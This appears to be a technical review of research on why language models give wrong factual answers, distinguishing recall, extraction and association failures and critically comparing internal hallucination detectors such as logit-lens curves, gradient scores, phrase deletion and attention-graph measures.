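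The researchers conclude that strong models have stored most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because an encoding rate near 100% leaves little room for a gap. A harder encoding test might show a larger gap.

Nearly all the models were also worse at reverse questions, a weakness known as the reversal curse. But when the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. The researchers take this to mean that the models have stored the link in both directions and can recognise an answer they can't produce.

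Some wrong options are easy to rule out, which weakens recognition as evidence that the model has stored a fact. For example, one question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the wrong options. Rewording a question without changing its direction made no significant difference.

The Gemma 3 models show the effect of size within one family. The last two columns here follow from the published profiles:

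| Gemma 3 model | Facts encoded | Encoded facts recalled directly | Recall failures as a share of unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 14% | 6% | 13% |
| 4B | 43% | 24% | 34% |
| 12B | 64% | 37% | 48% |
| 27B | 76% | 47% | 58% |

Figures from Calderon and colleagues suggest that larger models get better at recalling the facts they store, since the share of encoded facts recalled directly rises from 6% to 47%. Calderon and colleagues nonetheless conclude that a larger model stores more facts but doesn't necessarily get better at recalling them. Recall failures remain common because a larger model encodes many more facts that it can fail to recall. Encoding failures fall faster, so recall failures make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

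### Why the counts differ

Yu and colleagues test for the true answer, Cheang and colleagues test what the wrong answer depends on, and Calderon and colleagues test whether the model can produce the true answer elsewhere. The first two groups count wrong answers, while Calderon and colleagues count facts. So in Calderon and colleagues' count, a model that can say where Oasis played their first gig but not who played their first gig there has a recall failure, even if a user asks only the question it gets right.

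The two tests also use different cutoffs. Nearly all right answers pass the 1% test that defines extraction failures, but many would fail the stricter test for associated errors, whose cutoff is the average right answer. A looser cutoff there would raise the 16%, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate by how much.

The difference in questions shifts the results in the same direction. Yu and colleagues asked about attributes such as native languages and headquarters, for which the early layers may promote the true answer by chance. Cheang and colleagues asked for parents, spouses and birth dates, for which a chance match is much less likely. The share of associated errors also depends on the people chosen, and was far higher for popular people than for obscure ones.

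Differences between models are harder to interpret. GPT-J and Pythia are similar in size and answered the same type of questions, but extraction failures were less than half as common among GPT-J's errors as among Pythia's. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general knowledge than newer models, but this doesn't obviously explain the difference, because GPT-J answered a slightly larger share of its questions correctly than Pythia did. Another possible explanation is that the logit lens works less well on GPT-J's layers, although GPT-J's correct answers usually passed the same test.

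### Three categories that overlap only in part

Extraction failures, associated errors and recall failures are easy to confuse because all three suggest that the model had stored something useful. The following invented cases show how they differ. In each case, we assume that thinking doesn't help.

| Case | Extraction failure? | Associated error? | Recall failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model never learned that Obama was born in Honolulu and answers "Chicago" because of his career there | No | Yes | No |
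| A model guesses "Portland" for Brenda Johnston but can complete a passage about her with her true birthplace | No | No | Yes |
| A model never learned that Darrell Nulisch is from Dallas, but its early layers promote many American cities, including Dallas, and it guesses "Chicago" | Yes | No | No |

In the Johnston case, the model has stored the fact, but her name alone isn't enough for the model to recall it. An error can also belong to all three categories. If the model had stored "Honolulu", ranked it highly at Obama's name and still answered "Chicago" because Chicago is linked to him, all three tests would be positive. None of the three papers applied another's test to its own errors, so how much the categories overlap is unknown.

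Some errors fit none of these accounts well. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. Across eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37%. In many of these errors, the model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly, so it could recall the facts but didn't use them when comparing the two people.

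### Do stronger models make more of their errors on stored facts?

*HACK* (2025) took questions that models consistently answered correctly and changed the prompt. The models then got about 10% of them wrong, and some errors appeared even when the new prompt included an instruction to be truthful. This is a rate among known facts, not a share of all errors. If the rate stays at 10% as models learn more facts, failed access would probably account for a larger share of errors. A model that knows 20 of 100 facts would make 2 such errors, against up to 80 on facts it doesn't know. A model that knows 90 would make 9, against at most 10.

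Other behavioural tests don't show a steady increase. *On the Tip of the Tongue* tests 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters by giving them the first token of the true answer as a hint. It excludes one-token answers, which the hint would give away. The hint corrected 40–50% of errors in every model except the three weakest, where it corrected fewer. The share was about the same in the largest models as in mid-sized ones.

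The researchers also let two Llama models reason through each question 16 times. The 8B model was right at least once for 59% of its errors, but the 70B model for only 47%. If one success in 16 shows that a model has stored a fact, a smaller share of the larger model's errors were on facts it had stored.

Both methods can overestimate what a model knows. A first token narrows the choices (a city beginning with "P" that hosted the 1900 Olympics is easy to guess), and one of 16 attempts may be right by luck. Access also seems to be a matter of degree, since the first-token hint worked on about two thirds of the errors in which the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but on less than a third of those in which that token ranked below 1,000th.

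Differences between the question sets probably explain some of the disagreement. Calderon and colleagues used facts from Wikipedia, and the strongest models encode nearly all of them, which leaves little missing knowledge to cause errors. Missing knowledge would cause more errors on questions about more obscure subjects. The 72% for GPT-5.2 therefore applies to its errors on Wikipedia facts, and it could be much lower for questions about, say, local councillors.

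### What a shift would mean for detectors

None of these papers tested an internal detector on recall failures, so we can only infer what the findings mean for detectors. If access failures come to cause most errors, detectors that look for signs that the model knows little about the subject should catch a smaller share of errors. A model may enrich the subject fully and still select the wrong attribute, and the subject's vector and the attention to it may then both look normal. Something similar happened in Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuning experiment, where their detector's score stayed high while accuracy fell.

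Such detectors would still be of some use, because some recall failures should still look like missing knowledge. If the model recalls almost nothing from Johnston's name alone, its representation of her will contain little information, however well it could use a passage about her. Rare facts are also harder to recall, so familiarity should still predict errors to some extent.

Popularity appears to separate successes from failures less well in the stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, than in Llama-3-8B. A rough estimate from the published figures assumes equal numbers of facts about popular and obscure subjects and scores each fact only by its group. Llama-3-8B answered 52% correctly in Cheang and colleagues' most popular group and 5% in the least popular, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones, which gives 0.65.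 The comparison is only approximate because the questions and groups differ.

A detector that reads the prompt's last token gives its score before the model starts to think. In the strongest models, 10–20% of facts become available only with thinking, so a warning about one of these would be a false alarm if the model went on to find the answer. The same warning could help decide when the model should think, a problem that Calderon and Yona's summary of the work leaves open.

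Outsiders can't check any of this in GPT-5 or Gemini 3, because they can't read those models' internals. Gemma 3 27B is a better candidate because its weights are public and it has many failures of both kinds, with recall failures on 31.6% of the facts and encoding failures on 23.1%. Researchers could compare its subject vectors and attention contributions across the two groups, using only the questions it got wrong. If the recall failures looked like right answers on these measures, detectors of thin knowledge would miss them.

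## Can other signals catch the errors that subject attention misses?

Other signals might catch some of these errors. Attention to the subject does little better than chance on associated errors, so detecting them requires a different signal. Researchers have built detectors for errors that look similar, such as wrong answers about facts the model knows and wrong answers it keeps repeating. Most of these detectors reach AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 on their own tests. But none of the papers scored associated errors separately, so how well the detectors would catch the false "Chicago" depends on how closely their test errors resemble it.

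### Following the answer through the layers

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied facts that a model gets right in one wording and wrong in another. They wrote up to four wordings for each relation they took from CounterFact and ran the resulting prompts, more than 30,000 in all, through the chat version of Llama-2 7B. The model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but it completed "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

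The researchers used the logit lens and the tuned lens to track the probability of each answer's first token across layers at the last position. The tuned lens first corrects each layer's vector with a trained transformation. The probability of a right answer typically stayed near zero in the early layers and rose steeply around layer 20 of 32. For a wrong answer, the tuned lens often showed some probability from the first layers, while the logit lens showed it only in the last two layers. The steep rise comes at about the depth where extraction happens in the standard account. An answer that gains probability before then is more likely to be a guess.

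They also tracked the true answer in the runs that failed. At its best layer, it ranked first in 31% of these runs on average, compared with 78% of the successful ones. So in most failures, the true answer never ranked first at any layer. In some of the others, it ranked first until later layers suppressed it. Late MLPs contributed more to this suppression than attention did, which is further evidence that attention heads are not solely responsible for selection.

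The detector is a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the best boundary between two groups. Its input is the probability, at each layer, of the first token the model outputs, so it doesn't need the true answer. Using these probability curves from both lenses, it classified 87.9% of answers correctly for Llama-2 7B, 87.8% for the 13B version, 86.5% for OPT-6.7B and 82.2% for Pythia 6.9B.

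These figures are hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues don't state what share of the test answers were right. If 80% were wrong, a detector that marked every answer wrong would be 80% accurate. The logit-lens curve also ends at the model's final probability for the token, which is an ordinary confidence score, and they don't compare the detector with that score alone.

The random split between training and test prompts is another weakness, since it can put one wording of a fact in the training set and another in the test set. This kind of overlap can raise test scores. Tong and colleagues found that a probe on hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.77 on new people, but 0.90 when the training data included other questions about the same people.

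Many of the errors in this study also differ from associated errors. The researchers sorted a sample of about 200 by hand, and just over half named a wrong entity. The rest were irrelevant text or, as with Barrow, expressions of uncertainty. Expressing uncertainty doesn't depend on recalling an attribute, so the curve for such an answer should look unusual. In an associated error, recall works much as usual, so "Chicago" could rise in the middle layers just as a right answer does.

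### Errors that a model repeats

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for "stubborn" errors, which a model repeats confidently. They suggest that a fact learned from many different contexts has broad support in the model's weights, so small changes to the weights barely affect the answer. An error memorised from a few texts should be more fragile. Both answers have a low loss because the model gives them high probability, but the loss should rise more steeply for the error when the weights change.

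Measuring this steepness directly is expensive, so they use a gradient, which describes how the loss would change with small changes to the weights. They compute the gradient for the last layer twice, once on the normal question and once after adding random noise to the vectors of its tokens:

score = length of normal gradient × (1 − cosine between normal and noisy gradients)

A high score suggests an error. In an invented example, a normal gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 give a score of 1.4, while a length of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9 give 0.05. A separate program finds the name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan", and the gradients cover only that name's tokens.

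To collect stubborn errors, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept the questions on which the answers largely agreed. These are the AUROCs on that subset, next to the best of six other methods:

| Questions | Llama-2 7B: gradient score | Llama-2 7B: best other | Llama-3-8B: gradient score | Llama-3-8B: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
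| SQuAD | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The lead is large only on SQuAD. The 0.76 in the last row is also suspicious, because its method measures only how far sampled answers agree in meaning. If the sampled answers to each question in the subset really agreed, every question would get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5. The model must therefore repeat some of these errors less consistently than intended.

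The results also depend on how the answers are graded. On all answers, stubborn or not, the gradient score beat the other methods in all 12 combinations of model and dataset when the researchers graded by similarity of meaning, but in only 6 when they graded by shared words. Grading by similarity of meaning may be too lenient for short answers, since one film director's name can resemble another's.

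The theory doesn't fit the method well either. The proof assumes the normal gradient is zero, which would make the score zero for every answer. It also covers only small disturbances, while the default noise in Llama-3-8B is about 14 times as long as the vectors it disturbs. The kind of disturbance hardly mattered in some tests. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, for example, the AUROC was 0.81 both with noise and with just a blank space. Much of the signal may therefore come from the length of the normal gradient, which tends to shrink as the answer's probability approaches 1. If so, the score is partly another measure of confidence.

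The best evidence for the theory comes from a smaller experiment. Liew and colleagues measured the steepness directly for 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors, all with a probability above 80%. The steepness was 2.5 times as high for the errors on average, and its correlation with the gradient score was 0.86. Confidence could still explain the difference between facts and errors, but this is less likely because it varied only between 80% and 100%.

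Even if the theory is right, it may not help with "Chicago". Many texts link Obama to the city, so by the same reasoning the wrong answer could have broad support in the weights. The researchers also acknowledge that rare but true facts may look like errors. The score may therefore reflect how common an association is more than whether the answer is true.

### Removing the misleading words

Tong and colleagues' detector tests the effect of removing a misleading clue. In one prompt, a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The description mentions Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, and then rules out anyone associated with the All-Stars, which excludes Clapton. The model still chooses Clapton, perhaps because it links the record label more strongly to him.

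The detector compares the model's answer with an alternative:

margin = average log-probability of the answer's tokens − average log-probability of the alternative's tokens

It then works in two stages:

1. It divides the prompt into two-word pieces, replaces each in turn with an uninformative average vector, and records how the margin changes.
2. It deletes the piece with the largest effect from the text and repeats the first stage on what remains.

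Deleting the most influential phrase should switch a wrong answer to the right one, because the phrase was misleading, but should leave the two candidates close together if the answer was right, because the phrase was the best evidence for it. In one example, a model wrongly scored Peter Higgs 0.67 above Stephen Hawking, but scored Hawking 0.33 above Higgs without the words "received an honorary doctorate". In another, it correctly scored Shinya Yamanaka 1.63 above the other candidate, and deleting the most influential phrase cut his lead to 0.01.

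A further experiment shows that these clues affect what the model writes. The researchers took 91 wrong answers in which one clue favoured the right person and another favoured the wrong one, and sampled ten new answers to each question. The model named the right person 38% of the time. This rose to 52% when they neutralised the clue favouring the wrong person and fell to 15% when they neutralised the clue favouring the right one.

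They also trained three small models further on texts about invented people, varying how often each person appeared with a given institution. Mentioning the institution in a later question shifted the models towards the person who had appeared with it more often, even though the institution fitted both candidates. This is causal evidence that frequent associations can bias an answer.

Testing every piece takes many runs, so a cheaper version uses attention to choose which pieces to test. This saves 36–47% of the interventions on the main benchmarks. Attention thus guides the search, but the detector doesn't treat weak attention as a sign of error. These are the AUROCs of the cheaper version for Llama-3.1-8B, next to the best method of another kind that had no reference text:

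| Test | Attention-guided version | Best other |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA (which of two scientists fits?), known facts only | 0.906 | 0.730 |
| ScientistQA, all questions | 0.797 | 0.657 |
| TriviaQA | 0.946 | 0.873 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.743 | 0.806 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 0.915 | 0.869 |
| Athletes, musicians and buildings, after training on scientists | 0.922 | 0.753 |

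The other methods outperform subject attention on mathematics, where a hidden-state probe reached 0.806 and SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, reached 0.790. MiniCheck, a fact-checking program, also did better on scientists when it could read their full profiles, reaching 0.926 on known facts and 0.987 on all questions. Looking up the answer is still better when a reliable source is available.

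Besides the disturbances, the detector uses hidden states, which supply 80 of its 127 inputs. It also needs an alternative answer. On TriviaQA, the model chose between the reference answer and a fixed wrong one, so one of the two was always right, which a user can't guarantee. In a version without alternatives, the AUROC for Llama fell to 0.896 on TriviaQA and 0.873 on DROP, and for a Qwen model on DROP it fell from 0.907 to 0.728.

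It is also unclear why the method works. The researchers expect it to be best at catching errors in which the model has learned the facts but the prompt distracts it. They classify 57% of errors on the known-facts version of ScientistQA as this type, compared with 47% on GSM8K and only 11% on TriviaQA. Yet the method scored highest on TriviaQA and lowest on GSM8K. They caution that the classification rules differ between benchmarks, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

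The birthplace prompt would be a difficult case because Obama's name is both the source of the misleading association and the only clue to the right answer. Deleting the name removes the support for both "Chicago" and "Honolulu". The method seems better suited to questions that contain several clues.

### Using the whole attention pattern

Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, use all the attention weights. Like the earlier spectral detector, theirs treats attention as a graph of tokens, but it looks for bottlenecks, where information from many tokens has to pass through very few. A measure called Forman–Ricci curvature is low for links that form bottlenecks. It is slow to compute, so the detector uses simpler substitutes. For a link between tokens u and v, one of them is

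outgoingness(u, v) = total weight of links leaving u + total weight of links leaving v

The detector records a low, a middle and a high value of this measure for each attention head, along with the entropy of the head's attention, and feeds them to a linear probe.

The researchers tested four models on TruthfulQA and Natural Questions at two sampling temperatures. The AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 and were higher than those of both comparison methods, one of which was the spectral detector, in 13 of 16 cases. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' judgement in 87–92% of the cases they checked.

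Wrong answers coincided with more spread-out attention in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but with tokens attending more to themselves in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. Jalilifard and colleagues describe both patterns as impaired context sharing, but they are nearly opposite, so a probe trained on one model may not work on another. The researchers also acknowledge that their measures can't distinguish a failure to share context from missing knowledge.

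Statistics of this kind can vary with things other than truth. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B prewritten answers with planted errors, such as a wrong year. One of their statistics averages the logarithm of the attention that each token pays to itself. At the best layer in each case, it detected the largest errors in answers to history questions with an AUROC of 0.75. When they mixed history with multiplication and counting questions, the AUROC fell to 0.60, because the statistic varied more between subject areas than between right and wrong answers. It detected irrelevant answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.96.

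Yeats and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing each answer with six nearby ones. If the answer was a year, these were one, two or five years earlier or later. On the mixed questions, the AUROC for the smallest errors rose from 0.55 to 0.89. The subject's fame can't explain the gain, because the comparison holds the subject and the question fixed. A similar test could compare "Chicago" with other cities, but the experiment covered only numbers. The task may also have been easier than real error detection, because the model read the wrong answers rather than generating them. In an associated error, the model assigns the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

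### Errors that survive rewording

Kim and colleagues compared 14 existing methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Two of the methods use whole attention patterns. The researchers reworded each question up to 30 times. Some errors persisted in every wording, while others disappeared in at least one.

When the instructions allowed the models to say "I don't know", the share of errors that persisted confidently through every rewording fell from 36% to 4%. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of these remaining errors on average, compared with 36% of the errors that rewording could correct. Among these detectors, those that read internal states were best at catching persistent errors. This is encouraging for internal detection, but results varied widely between methods, and a detector can easily achieve a low miss rate by flagging many right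 answers.

Persistence is a different property from association. A model might answer "Chicago" to every version of the birthplace question, or it might switch to "Honolulu" when the wording changes. Jiang and colleagues studied only errors that at least one wording corrects. Liew and colleagues checked only whether an error recurred when the same wording was repeated, so their stubborn errors could belong to either group in this comparison.

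### Longer text and reasoning models

In free text, a detector based on attention to the subject first has to find the subject. Testing every two-word piece or using a whole-pattern detector avoids this step. The gradient method similarly has to find the name in the answer. When Liew and colleagues scored the whole answer instead, the AUROC on Natural Questions with Llama-2 7B fell from 0.70 to 0.61. They suggest that ordinary words such as "was" dilute the signal. Using Llama-3-8B to find the name raised the AUROC to 0.75, so the method's accuracy depends on how well the name is found.

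A long answer can also contain several claims, some true and some false. The layer-by-layer curves of Jiang and colleagues follow only the first token, so they are of little use for detecting a mistake three sentences later. Jalilifard and colleagues give each answer a single score, and in their manual checks they counted an answer as wrong if even a small part of it was wrong. Such a score could warn a reader that a biography may contain an error but couldn't show which date to check. They tested only short English answers to single questions, and say they haven't verified the method on longer text or conversations.

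Attention to the subject may also miss errors in questions with two reasoning steps. In "the capital of the country where Obama was born", the second step is about the United States, which the prompt doesn't name. A model could recall the country correctly and then get the capital wrong, even though its attention to "Obama" looked normal. A detector would have to check each step where it happens.

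Mathematics problems give some indirect evidence about answers that take several steps. Removing misleading words scored only 0.74 to 0.76 on GSM8K across three models. Tong and colleagues suggest that these errors arise over many steps and don't depend on one misleading phrase. The gradient method scored much higher on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, reaching 0.97 for Llama-3-8B under one labelling method and 0.86 under the other. This is surprising because the method is built around names, and programs that recognise names don't usually mark numbers.

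Models that reason before answering may write hundreds or thousands of tokens between the question and the answer. If the reasoning already contains "Honolulu", the model can copy it from there, so the relevant attention at the final answer may go to the reasoning rather than to Obama's name. The detector would then have to find the earlier position where the model first recalled the city. Tong and colleagues also cite evidence that step-by-step reasoning can obscure internal signs of error.

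Jalilifard and colleagues included Qwen3-32B to test whether their signal works in a reasoning model. They report that the signal performed worst on Qwen and suggest that the model's explicit reasoning is the cause. But the signal's average AUROC on Qwen was 0.784, barely below the 0.788 on Mistral 7B, which isn't a reasoning model. Qwen also differs from the other models in size and design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

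Some of these detectors also need more than ordinary access to a model's internals. The gradient method has to backpropagate through the last layer, and attention-based methods need attention weights that the fastest implementations don't store. Outsiders can't use either method on closed models, which still make this kind of error. When Tong and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 1,500 questions about pairs of athletes, musicians and buildings, it got 11% wrong. An outsider could delete phrases from such a question and ask it again, which needs no access to the internals but takes many more queries.
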